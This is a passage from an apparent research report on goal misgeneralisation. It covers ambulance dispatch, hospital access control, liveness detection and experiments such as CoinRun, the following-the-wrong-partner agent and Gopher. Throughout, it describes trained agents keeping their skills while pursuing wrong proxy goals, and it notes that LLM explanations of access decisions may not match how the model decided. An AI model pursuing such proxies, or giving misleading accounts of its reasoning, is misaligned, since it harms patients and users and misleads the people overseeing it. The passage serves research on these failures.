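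If San Francisco added crisis teams, none of these programs could use them properly, because the programs' inputs include places and numbers of vehicles but not the caller's complaint or the crew's skills. Mistakes caused by such missing information do not count as goal misgeneralisation.

### What a minute is worth

Average response time is itself a proxy for patient outcomes, and it counts a minute of delay equally for every patient. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer justify using it with a Canadian study of cardiac arrest, in which each additional minute before defibrillation reduced the chance of survival by 23%. But Dean notes that faster responses are linked to better survival only for a relatively small group of patients with critical emergencies.

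Suppose a new policy reaches nine patients with minor injuries 1 minute sooner and one patient in cardiac arrest 2 minutes later. The average response time improves by 0.7 minutes, so training a program to minimise the average would favour this policy. If the 23% loss compounds each minute, the patient in cardiac arrest loses about 41% of the original chance of survival.

This kind of misspecification is widespread. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* (Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 183 publications from 2010 to 2024 and found that response time was the main measure of performance. It recommends clinically meaningful time measures.

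Survival would be closer to the true goal than response time, but harder to train on. Most callers would survive whichever unit came, so their outcomes are of little use for learning which unit to send. For the rest, as with the psychiatric calls discussed earlier, the record includes only the outcome with the unit that was sent. Response time is available for every call within minutes, which helps explain why it has been the standard measure for so long.

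### Changed demand

Dispatch programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, which uses trial and error to earn a higher reward, could in principle learn the value of keeping a unit in reserve. Little is known about how they behave when demand changes. A literature search found no reinforcement-learning ambulance dispatcher from 2025 or 2026 that researchers had tested under clearly changed demand.

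The closest candidate is *OPTIC-ER* (2025), a dispatcher intended for underserved African communities. It was trained on 2,000 incidents, with a reward of up to 1 point for a perfect dispatch, then tested on 500 unseen ones. The paper reports that it made the best choice in all 500, although they were harder than the training incidents. This rules out simple memorisation, but harder incidents differ from changed demand, in which calls come at new times or from new places. With a score of 100%, there are also no errors to show where the policy would fail.

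Research on other vehicles has gone further. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) trains programs to move empty ride-hailing cars to where passengers will need them. The programs learn from historical demand, and the paper then tests them on three altered versions of it. The first adds slight random noise, the second shuffles the order of the evening's busy and quiet periods, and the third adds a sudden rush in one corner of the city between 8 and 9 p.m., as after a concert. An ambulance study could use almost the same design, with a stadium accident in place of the concert.

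*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared a controller trained on a single pattern of journeys with one trained on several, testing both on patterns chosen to differ from those in training. On one of these, the single-pattern controller delayed eastbound traffic more than the conventional controller used for comparison. The controller trained on several patterns performed better, especially on the busier movements. The researchers add that streams with very little traffic may receive less priority, because the reward is based on total delay at the junction. A dispatch system trained on average response time could neglect a remote district with few calls for the same reason.

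This is not enough to call the single-pattern controller a case of goal misgeneralisation, because it may simply have become worse at reducing total delay.

All these tests also change only how many requests come from each location. In the running example, the damage comes from a change in which vehicle is the right one to send, and a dispatcher could pass every test of changed demand without encountering that kind of change.

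### New kinds of help

Ambulance services have been adding alternatives to the standard ambulance for years, but Zahorka and colleagues found that many models of these services still include only reaching patients quickly and taking them to hospital. According to the review, most services use the closest-idle rule. It also lists *priority dispatching*, which picks the type of vehicle according to the urgency of the call and sends the next-best suitable unit. This is close to the better rule in the running example, so some services already have a similar rule in their written procedures and do not need a program to discover it.

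A crew's suitability for a call is harder to specify than its distance. *Multi-criteria assignment problems for optimising the emergency medical services (EMS)* proposes a dispatch model that weighs a crew's speciality against its arrival time, with each ambulance given one speciality level between 0 and 1. A single level works if some crews can simply do more than others, but it would not describe a crisis team, which is better than an ambulance for a psychiatric emergency and worse for a heart attack. The level would have to depend on the patient as well as the crew.

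The dispatcher may also be wrong about how sick the patient is. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* simulates Seoul with two types of ambulance, advanced and basic, and two levels of severity that call-takers sometimes confuse. A learned policy did better than a greedy one that considered only the present call. But a program trained on call-takers' classifications could follow the rule "send the closest unit able to help" exactly and still send a basic crew to a patient who was much sicker than the call-taker had recorded.

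Some new options cannot be ranked by distance alone. In Auckland, volunteers can reach a person in cardiac arrest before the ambulance, but a volunteer may not accept the alert. *Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* uses simulation to learn which volunteers to alert and when. In its mathematical model, the best policy stops alerting people once someone accepts. Until then, it compares the closest remaining volunteer's travel time with a threshold to decide whether to alert another. Closeness is therefore one input to a decision about how many people to disturb. The paper describes the detailed results as specific to Auckland.

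The closest-idle rule fits a nurse line even less well, because a nurse on the telephone has no travel time. A program that learned this rule may never choose the nurse if the software leaves the distance blank, and may choose the nurse for everyone if the software enters zero. Both mistakes come from how an engineer filled in one field, so neither would be evidence of what the program was optimizing for before the nurse line opened.

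### Nurse-line prompts in Seattle

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, The Seattle Times, 2026) reports that AI software from the Danish company Corti listens to all medical calls to the city's emergency number. If the software rates a call as suitable for the city's nurse line, it shows the dispatcher a message. The nurse line is a call centre in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, and it can direct people with minor problems to telemedicine or a clinic. The fire department began using the live prompts in December 2023 and did not tell callers or the public.

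The department describes its approach as conservative. Its assistant chief, Chris Lombard, said that dispatchers have the final say on every call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. He said the purpose was to help them identify suitable calls more consistently. A Corti spokesperson said that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols and that the company's role is to support their clinical judgement, not replace it.

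In 2024, a Corti news release quoted the department's medical director crediting the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department has since corrected the figure to 32%, and Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols. The medical director said in 2025 that the hoped-for consistency between dispatchers had not appeared, but he was still positive about the system and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

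A 32% increase could leave callers better or worse off. If dispatchers had been sending ambulances to many people who needed only advice, the prompts corrected an old habit. But the prompts may also have diverted people who needed an ambulance. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), includes a study by Wang and colleagues that illustrates how both can happen at once. The study's model overrated the urgency of 31.1% of cases, compared with 45.7% for call-centre specialists, but underrated 8.1%, compared with 6.7%. A service that counted only the ambulances it saved would miss the increase in underrated cases.

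The Seattle department told Beekman that it had no measures to share of how the AI affects callers' outcomes. Callers sent to the nurse line may still need an ambulance, but the usual response-time standards do not apply to them, and the city does not track how long they wait. If a future program were trained on response times alone, its score would leave out these callers, and diverting a difficult call would score as well as answering it quickly. There is no evidence that anyone trained the Seattle system this way.

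*Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, links the software to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. The lawsuit in Beekman's article concerns a woman who waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher sent her to the nurse line. She called in 2022, more than a year before the live prompts began, so the prompts cannot have caused the delay. The nurse line's looser standards are separate from the AI and remain in force.

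No public evidence shows that the Seattle system learned a proxy. To show that it did, investigators would need to take a sample of prompted calls, get an independent judgement of what each caller needed, and look for a pattern in the software's mistakes. If it had learned to treat a calm voice as a sign of a minor problem, for example, its wrong prompts would cluster among callers who were calm but seriously ill. Investigators would also need to check whether Corti's training labels contained the same fault. If they did, the failure would not be goal misgeneralisation.

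Leaving the final decision to the dispatcher gives some protection, but it also makes the system's contribution harder to measure. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Blomberg and colleagues in which software that listened for cardiac arrest detected 85.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% under usual dispatch. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of cases and those without them 90.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct. The number of calls that Seattle dispatchers diverted likewise depends on both the prompts and the dispatchers' willingness to follow them.

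### Learned dispatchers in service

Literature searches found no deployed dispatcher shown to have learned "closest" as its aim. The review by Lee and colleagues, which covers articles from January 2021 to August 2026, reports none either. But the review excluded conference papers and preprints, and a city could have such a dispatcher without publishing anything about it, so finding none is only weak evidence that the problem does not occur.

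There are also few dispatch systems in which this failure could occur. Of the 18 studies in the review, 11 were about recognising or classifying patients and only five were about dispatch decisions. Those five covered prioritising calls, predicting response times for drone deliveries or planning routes. None trained a program to choose between several ambulances for one caller. No study used reinforcement learning, and none of the 11 that developed new models checked them on independent data from elsewhere, a test that might reveal a proxy. Lee and colleagues describe AI as still far from routine use in emergency medical services.

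Ambulance services that send the closest unit mostly follow a fixed rule that people chose. When the fleet changes, that rule can become as wrong as a learned dispatcher's, but managers can read it and quickly replace it. With a learned dispatcher, they would first have to discover that it was following the rule.

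## Access control

An access-control system decides whether a person may open a file, a patient's record or a door. Most organisations base these decisions on rules that people wrote. In *role-based* access control, administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. *HONEYBEE* (2025) gives the example of physicians who can see only the parts of patient records relevant to their specialism. In *attribute-based* access control, a rule compares facts about the person with facts about the thing requested, as in "students may read documents from their own department".

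Writing and updating such rules for thousands of people is slow, so researchers have tried to learn them from logs. Each log entry contains facts about the person, facts about the record or door, and the decision to grant or refuse access. A program trains on these entries until it can predict the decision, and its predictions are then used to decide new requests. The program can err by granting access it should refuse (*over-permission*) or by refusing access it should grant (*under-permission*).

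### A hospital log with no distinguishing cases

The hospital, like the city with the dispatcher, is an illustration. One of its wards has 10 clinicians and 30 patients. Each clinician treats 6 patients, so 60 of the 300 possible pairs of clinician and patient are treatment pairs. The hospital wants clinicians to open only the records of the patients they treat.

The log contains approvals for 40 of the 60 treatment pairs and some refusals, all for people from other wards who were not treating the patient. The other 240 pairs on the ward never appear, because clinicians had no reason to request records of patients they weren't treating. This gap resembles the selective labels in dispatch records.

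Each log entry includes the person's ward and whether the person is on the patient's treatment list. The rules "same ward" and "treats this patient" both fit every entry. The dispatcher's record had 50 calls that counted against its proxy, but this log has no entries that distinguish the two rules, so even perfect training could produce either one.

Suppose the program learns to grant access whenever a staff member and a patient belong to the same ward. The hospital then brings in remote doctors and temporary staff, and starts transferring patients between wards more often. A ward doctor asks a remote stroke specialist to look at a patient's scan. The specialist is on the treatment list but belongs to no ward, so the program refuses access, which is an under-permission. An agency nurse covering the ward looks after 6 patients, but the program lets her open all 30 records, including her neighbour's,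 which is an over-permission. A transfer can cause both errors at once, because a surgeon on the old ward who still treats the patient loses access, while everyone on the new ward gains it, including staff who don't treat the patient.

The specialist notices the refusal immediately and can telephone someone to fix it, but the delay could be serious for a stroke patient. The nurse has no reason to report her extra access, and once she has read the record, the hospital cannot undo it. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) draws the same contrast for organisations in general. Staff quickly report wrong refusals, but wrong grants are hard to detect, and a hacker who gets into the system can use them too.

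A hospital can build these costs into the program. If the program gives a probability *p* that a request is legitimate, granting has the lower expected cost when

*p* > cost of a wrong grant / (cost of a wrong grant + cost of a wrong refusal)

If a wrong grant is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the program should grant access only when it puts the probability that the request is legitimate above 90%. In an emergency, a wrong refusal might be nine times as bad as a wrong grant, and the threshold would fall to 10%. But neither threshold fixes a program that has learned "same ward", because it may give the nurse a probability of 99% and the specialist 1%.

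### Mining rules from sparse logs

*Policy mining* extracts readable rules from a log of access requests. In 2018, Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin published Rhapsody, a mining algorithm designed for *sparse* logs, which contain less than 10% of all possible requests. Cotrini Jimenez's thesis explains how the algorithm works. Real logs are usually sparse, and nearly all their entries are approvals, because people mostly request what they are allowed to have.

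A policy mined from an access log has to grant permissions beyond those in the log, or it would refuse everyone who had not asked before. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) therefore allows "over-assignments", which are permissions that the log does not show anyone using. Deciding how many to allow is difficult.

The thesis works through an organisation with 48 people and one permission. These are the groups that matter:

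| Group | People | Approved in the log | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All French staff | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 (none asked) | 0 |
| All engineers | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| French engineers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| American engineers | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

A rule's *confidence* is the share of all the requests it would grant that appear in the log as approved. By this measure, "admit all French staff" scores higher than "admit all engineers", although the log contains no evidence that French technicians need access.

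Testing the rules on held-out log entries doesn't reveal the problem. In the thesis's example, a standard learning method trains on part of the log and learns to admit all French staff and all engineers. It then decides every held-out request correctly, because none comes from a French technician, whom the rules would wrongly admit. Ordinary accuracy favours over-permissive rules because it rewards a broad rule for every legitimate request it grants and doesn't penalise it for granting access that nobody has yet tried to use. A log of normal work also contains few of the requests that a malicious user would make.

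Rhapsody replaces confidence with *reliability*, which also checks the groups inside a rule. For a rule *r*,

Rel(*r*) = the lowest Conf(*r* and *r′*), over all added conditions *r′* for which "*r* and *r′*" covers at least *T* requests

With *T* = 4, the rule for French staff has a reliability of 0 because of the technicians, and the rule for engineers has a reliability of 0.5 because of the American engineers. Rhapsody keeps a rule if its reliability is at least a chosen minimum, here 0.3, and if it would grant no request that was refused in the log. If several rules cover exactly the same requests, it keeps the shortest.

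In the hospital, reliability would eliminate "same ward", because "same ward but not on the treatment list" covers 240 pairs, none of them approved. "Treats this patient" has a confidence of 40/60, or 0.67. "Treats this patient and works on the same ward" covers the same pairs, so Rhapsody would keep the shorter rule, which also admits the remote specialist. But a shorter rule can also grant too much access. In a company whose programmers are all Italian, Cotrini Jimenez prefers "all programmers" to "all Italian programmers". If the company later hires programmers abroad for a different project, the shorter rule gives them access that the log doesn't support.

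The thesis also changes the test to *universal cross-validation*, which penalizes a policy for grants outside the log. Suppose the hospital trains on 32 of the ward's 40 approvals and holds back 8. Both rules grant all 8, so ordinary testing would give both a perfect score. But "treats this patient" covers 28 pairs outside the training data, and only 8 of them are held-out approvals, a precision of 29%. "Same ward" covers 268, which gives a precision of 3%. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of held-out approvals that a rule grants, is 0.44 for the better rule and 0.06 for the proxy.

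Cotrini Jimenez tested Rhapsody on logs from Amazon and a computer lab at ETH Zurich, and on small artificial organisations. In most cases its policies granted over 80% of the held-out approved requests and almost none of the refused ones. In the artificial organisations, an older method based on confidence wrongly granted more than 10% of refused requests. When tuned to avoid this, it granted less than 40% of legitimate requests.

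In return, Rhapsody accepts under-permissions, where people who should have access are denied it. In the 48-person example, American secretaries should have access, but the mined policy denies it because none of them has asked. Cotrini Jimenez considers this a reasonable risk because a group absent from the log probably makes few requests, leaving administrators little to correct. That argument works for a stable organisation, but it may fail when the organisation changes. Remote doctors are absent from the hospital's log only because the hospital had none, and once they start work they may need records every hour.

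Rules mined from an access log can also copy grants of access that were mistakes, just as a program trained on dispatchers' choices copies their mistakes. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) therefore requires mining methods to tolerate some noise in the log.

### Neural networks in place of rules

*Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the rules with a neural network. The network uses whatever facts an organisation already stores about people and resources, such as joining dates, to estimate the probability that each operation someone might request should be allowed. It grants the request if this probability is above 0.5, which treats wrongly granting access and wrongly denying it as equally serious errors.

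They used two datasets from Amazon and eight artificial ones with about 4,500 to 6,000 users each. To make the artificial data, they generated random access rules and then created users and resources to fit them. In the more complex datasets they hid some facts from the network, because real decisions often depend on information that is missing from the data. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

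On most of the balanced datasets, the network granted fewer than 5% of the requests it should have refused and more than 95% of the legitimate ones. Rhapsody made very few wrong grants but allowed only 20% to 85% of legitimate requests, depending on the dataset. The network did worse on unbalanced data. In one Amazon dataset, where about 93% of the entries are approvals, it granted a large share of the requests it should have refused. The F1 score barely reflects this problem, since a program that granted every request there would score about 0.96. Nobi and colleagues suggest raising the threshold or giving the rarer decision more weight in training.

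They describe the test entries as unseen, but those entries came from the same datasets as the training entries, and in the artificial data the same rules produced both. The test therefore shows how the network handles new requests in an unchanged organisation, not how it would handle a new kind of employee. A held-out fifth of the hospital's log would contain no remote doctors, so a network that had learned "same ward" would decide every entry correctly.

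Administrators can't read a network's weights as they would a rule, so Nobi and colleagues tried two methods of explaining its decisions. One of them, *Integrated Gradients*, scores how strongly each input influenced a decision. To check the scores, they took 4,581 refused requests and replaced the most influential input with its value from an approved request. This turned about 5% of the refusals into grants. Replacing the second most influential input as well raised the figure to about a third, and further replacements took it past half, but after the sixth it fell below 40%. The scores identified inputs that mattered but didn't show how the network combined them.

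The second method trains a small decision tree to copy the network's probabilities, so that people can read its rules. These rules only approximate the network. In the hospital they could also be misleading, because ward and treatment list agree on every entry in the log. A tree that splits on the treatment list could copy a network that uses only the ward, and the administrator would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the correct rule. Matched-pair tests would reveal the error by giving the network requests that differ only in the ward.

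### Language models as gatekeepers

A language model can make access decisions without training on an organisation's log, because it already has general knowledge about apps, jobs and privacy. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 307 phone users, who made 14,682 decisions about whether apps should have access to things such as the user's location, contacts or microphone.

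In six of the tasks, the app had no good reason for its request, so the right answer was to refuse. Users refused only 55% of the time, so a program trained to copy them would have learned from labels that were often too permissive. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. Groschupp and colleagues found that some models granted access when a justification sounded plausible, for example that a booking app is a location-based service and so needs the user's location. Such a model could be using "this kind of app uses location" as a proxy for "this request needs location", but six tasks are too few to establish this. In six other tasks, the request was essential to what the user was doing, and all the models granted it.

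The researchers then gave two models a short statement of each user's privacy preferences. GPT-4o allowed something the user had refused in 10.4% of decisions, down from 16.4%, and refused something the user had allowed in 19.2%, up from 17.2%. Mistral Medium 3 changed in the same directions overall. But on the six unjustified requests, it allowed what users had refused in 8.8% of decisions, up from 4.4%, so following a person's stated preferences more closely can make a system less safe.

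Users also reviewed some of GPT-4o's decisions along with its explanations. When the model refused a request they had allowed, they accepted its decision about 60% of the time, compared with 27% when it allowed a request they had refused. This suggests that many of the original approvals were careless, although persuasive explanations could also have changed users' minds.

One safeguard is to let the model decide only when it is confident and to pass other requests to a person. GPT-4o's confidence was higher on tasks where more users agreed with its decision (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1's confidence had no such relation to agreement, so with that model the safeguard may send the wrong requests to a person.

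*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) defines a set of permitted requests for each role in an organisation, including those it inherits from roles below it, and the model should refuse everything else. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out that this behaviour is hard to ensure because a language model produces free text, whereas a database check gives a fixed answer. A larger model may not help. In *Say What You Mean* (2025), where models use written policies to decide requests for connected devices, Llama 3.3 70B performed poorly despite its size.

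*LLMAC* (2026) proposes using a language model both to make access decisions and to explain them. These explanations are easy to read but may not describe how the model reached its decisions. A model that relied on "same ward" to grant the agency nurse access could still produce an explanation that describes her as part of the patient's care team.

### Checking for a live face

A face-recognition system at a door must also check that a live person is in front of the camera, not a picture or a video. Developers train *liveness detectors* to do this on images labelled as live or fake. If the two kinds of image also differ in lighting or camera quality, a detector can learn that difference instead.

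Researchers look for this problem by training a detector on one collection of images and testing it on another with different cameras, lighting and types of fake. Lorenz, George and Marcel ran this test on 24 large pretrained image models, using four collections, in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026). They left the models unchanged and trained only a final layer to separate live faces from fakes. They also tested two specialised detectors. Their error measure is the average of the share of live faces rejected and the share of fakes accepted, so guessing gives about 50%. The table shows results for two detectors trained on the MSU-MFSD collection.

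| Detector | Error on the same collection | Error on the three others |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, a pretrained model | 4.4% | 14.7% to 45.3% |
| DeepPixBiS, a specialised detector | 7.9% | 36.5% to 49.7% |

The pretrained model did better, but on at least one new collection its performance was close to guessing. The average also doesn't show which type of error increased. A detector that rejected everyone and one that accepted everyone would both score 50%, although the first would only lock people out and the second would provide no protection.

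Several papers attribute such drops to traits of the recording. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) says detectors frequently overfit to the conditions in which the images were taken. *Cross-ethnicity Face Anti-spoofing Recognition Challenge* (2020) warns that a detector trained in the ordinary way may learn arbitrary cues that don't reliably indicate a fake. In *Look Locally Infer Globally* (2020), a detector transferred better from one collection to another than the reverse, probably because the first had sharper images. The detector also rejected some live faces in uneven lighting.

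This evidence is mostly indirect, because two collections differ in many ways at once. *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) argues that overall scores can't separate the effects of the camera, the image resolution and the type of fake. The background is not always a harmful cue. In *Learn Convolutional Neural Network for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2014), detectors given some background around the face transferred better than those given the face alone, though still poorly. A new camera may also shift all of a detector's scores, making the old threshold unsuitable even if the detector still ranks live faces above fakes.

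The tests clearly show that a good score on one collection doesn't carry over to another. They don't show that a detector competently pursues some other goal, and an error near 50% looks more like a capability failure. One response is to train on more varied data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) follows a common procedure of training on three collections and testing on the fourth, which makes the traits of any one camera less useful to the detector.

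### Written rules and refusal by default

People can read a written access rule and quickly replace it, as they can with dispatch rules. Before the first remote doctor started, an administrator could read "same ward" in the rule and see that it would shut the doctor out. Nobi and colleagues note that changing a network's policy means adjusting its weights, which can make the network forget other things it has learned.

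Many defenders of written policy combine it with *refusal by default*, where the system refuses any request that no rule allows. New kinds of staff then start with no access. Most mistakes in their permissions will therefore be missing access that they need, which they will report.

Refusal by default gives no protection against a rule that is too broad. If an administrator had written "same ward", the agency nurse could still open all 30 records. Misuse by insiders is also well documented in organisations where people write the policies. Cotrini Jimenez cites a 2018 Verizon report in which 54% of healthcare data breaches involved insiders, though the figure does not show how many of those insiders had more access than their jobs required. The studies of learned systems by Cotrini Jimenez, Nobi, Groschupp and Lorenz document errors on stored logs, survey questions and image collections, but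 none covers a system controlling access in a working organisation.

The main drawback of refusing access by default is that it blocks staff who need it. Suppose 20 remote doctors each need 15 records on their first day, and each refusal takes 5 minutes to resolve. The hospital loses 25 hours of doctors' time, and some patients wait for treatment. Administrators can respond by adding exceptions, but Cotrini Jimenez warns that these make a policy convoluted. According to Nobi and colleagues, administrators also save themselves work by giving staff more access than they need, so a strict default can leave them with too much. A hospital could instead let clinicians override a refusal in an emergency, and review every override afterwards.

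Nobi and colleagues suggest running a network alongside written policies, for monitoring or auditing, rather than replacing the policies straight away. If a request needed approval from both, the hospital would wrongly grant fewer requests, but the ward program would keep refusing the stroke specialist even after an administrator had written a rule to admit her. She would get in if the written policy decided whenever the two disagreed. They also propose using such disagreements to tune the network further, which would give the ward program the distinguishing cases its log lacked.

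## Experiments in which agents kept their skill and pursued the wrong goal

There is no confirmed case in a working dispatch or access-control system, so the direct evidence comes from simulated worlds. Researchers can hold one feature of these worlds fixed throughout training, then change it and watch what the trained agent does. Two papers reported the first demonstrations. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play video games, and Shah and colleagues added examples from other simulated worlds and from language models.

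### The coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

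The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training had rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, so the feedback was correct, but the agent's score on that same reward fell when the coin moved.

Training on 100,000 levels did not prevent this, because the levels varied in their platforms and enemies but not in where the coin lay. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training method, agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins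 anywhere in the level.

In the city's record of 10,000 calls, 2% would be 200 distinguishing calls, four times as many as it has. The comparison is loose, though, because a coin can only move around a kind of level that the agent already knows, so a few random positions show the agent most of what can change. The dispatcher's old calls would not include a crisis team, however many of them there were.

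The two papers differ on whether the original agent responded to the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that treated the coin as invisible would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests they touched it only by accident.

Running to the end fits two proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall". To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so its actions fitted "move right". The network also had a *critic*, a second output that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same training had produced two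 different proxies, so inspecting only the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

### Two mazes and a surplus of keys

In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, which they made larger for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is less encouraging than the CoinRun result, possibly because going to the corner is still nearly right when the cheese is near it, whereas moving right is completely wrong when the coin is in the middle of a level.

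In the second maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location gave it no clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Rewards for "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" would have been identical throughout training, so Langosco and colleagues count the result as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines.

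In the last game, Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key, and keys themselves earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already held, which the screen displayed in a corner.

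The keys resemble the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent stopped at a useful step and never reached the goal. In Keys and Chests, however, the reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it was rewarded for opening a chest.

### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a three-dimensional world with coloured spheres. In each game, the agent had to visit the spheres in an order chosen at random, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training, a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order was sometimes present, but it could vanish partway through a game. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner had gone.

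The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next, even though it received its latest reward as an input and so had the information to notice the mistake and explore on its own. For comparison, the researchers kept a good partner but turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure.

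This example is less contrived than the others because the agent came from another team's research on learning by imitation, and that team had not designed the environment to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues did, however, choose the misleading partner. The original team never rewarded the agent for following its partner, but it did train the agent to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner easier to use as a guide.

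Sometimes a proxy fails simply because the agent runs for longer than it did in training. In the monster world described earlier, Shah and colleagues trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200. As with the dispatcher's 50 unusual calls, the short games contained evidence against the proxy, since apples earned a reward and shields never did, but that evidence was too weak to change what the agent learned.

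Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, without any reinforcement learning. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as "j + o − 6" after prompting a person for the value of each letter. Every example had exactly two unknown letters. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given "6 + 2", it responded "What's 6?" and gave the result, 8, only after getting an answer. The instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, so the intended behaviour was clear. Gopher behaved as if at least one question had to come before the result.

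Gopher's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition because the examples contained no errors. But a sceptic could argue that Gopher had no goal and copied the pattern of the examples, and could make a similar argument about the closest-idle dispatcher.

### Preferences in 276 test environments

Most of these experiments gave each agent one test, in a situation where two goals called for different actions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically varied the training and measured what each agent preferred afterwards.

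Their agents moved through small mazes, each with a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it, and a game ended after 200 moves. The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, which was always red or black. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108. To test their predictions, they later added agents that had trained with a *distractor*, a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

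During testing, each maze contained two objects. The researchers added the color green, circles and hollow diamonds, none of which had been part of a goal, so there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents were not trained to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system for rating chess players. This system assumes that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the gap between their scores. They fitted each agent's scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Agents preferred the higher-scoring object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could match all three preferences of an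 agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The agents therefore had fairly consistent rankings, even of objects they had never been trained to reach.

After training on a single goal, agents tended to pursue objects that shared the goal's shape more than objects that shared its colour. Of the individual features, crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Training on one feature could also change how much an agent valued another that was not part of the goal, an effect Brown and Young call *feature confusion*.

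In Langosco and colleagues' second maze, agents followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young attribute their own agents' preference for shape to the type of image network they used, which earlier studies had found to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues used the same broad type of network, so that can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments also used different objects and network designs, and either could have affected which feature was easier to learn. An engineer therefore could not assume that a preference for shape found in one maze would hold in another.

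Agents trained on one goal and then another continued to value features of the first, even if the second had neither its colour nor its shape. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and valued the second goal's new feature less. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red plus would learn less about pluses than one that had never seen the cross. Swapping the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, because in both cases training teaches little about a new feature when another already earns the reward.

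### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences from the goals it had trained on, without having to test it. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The ten numbers, together with a table that all agents share, give a value to each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value, *v*, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

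*p* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*)

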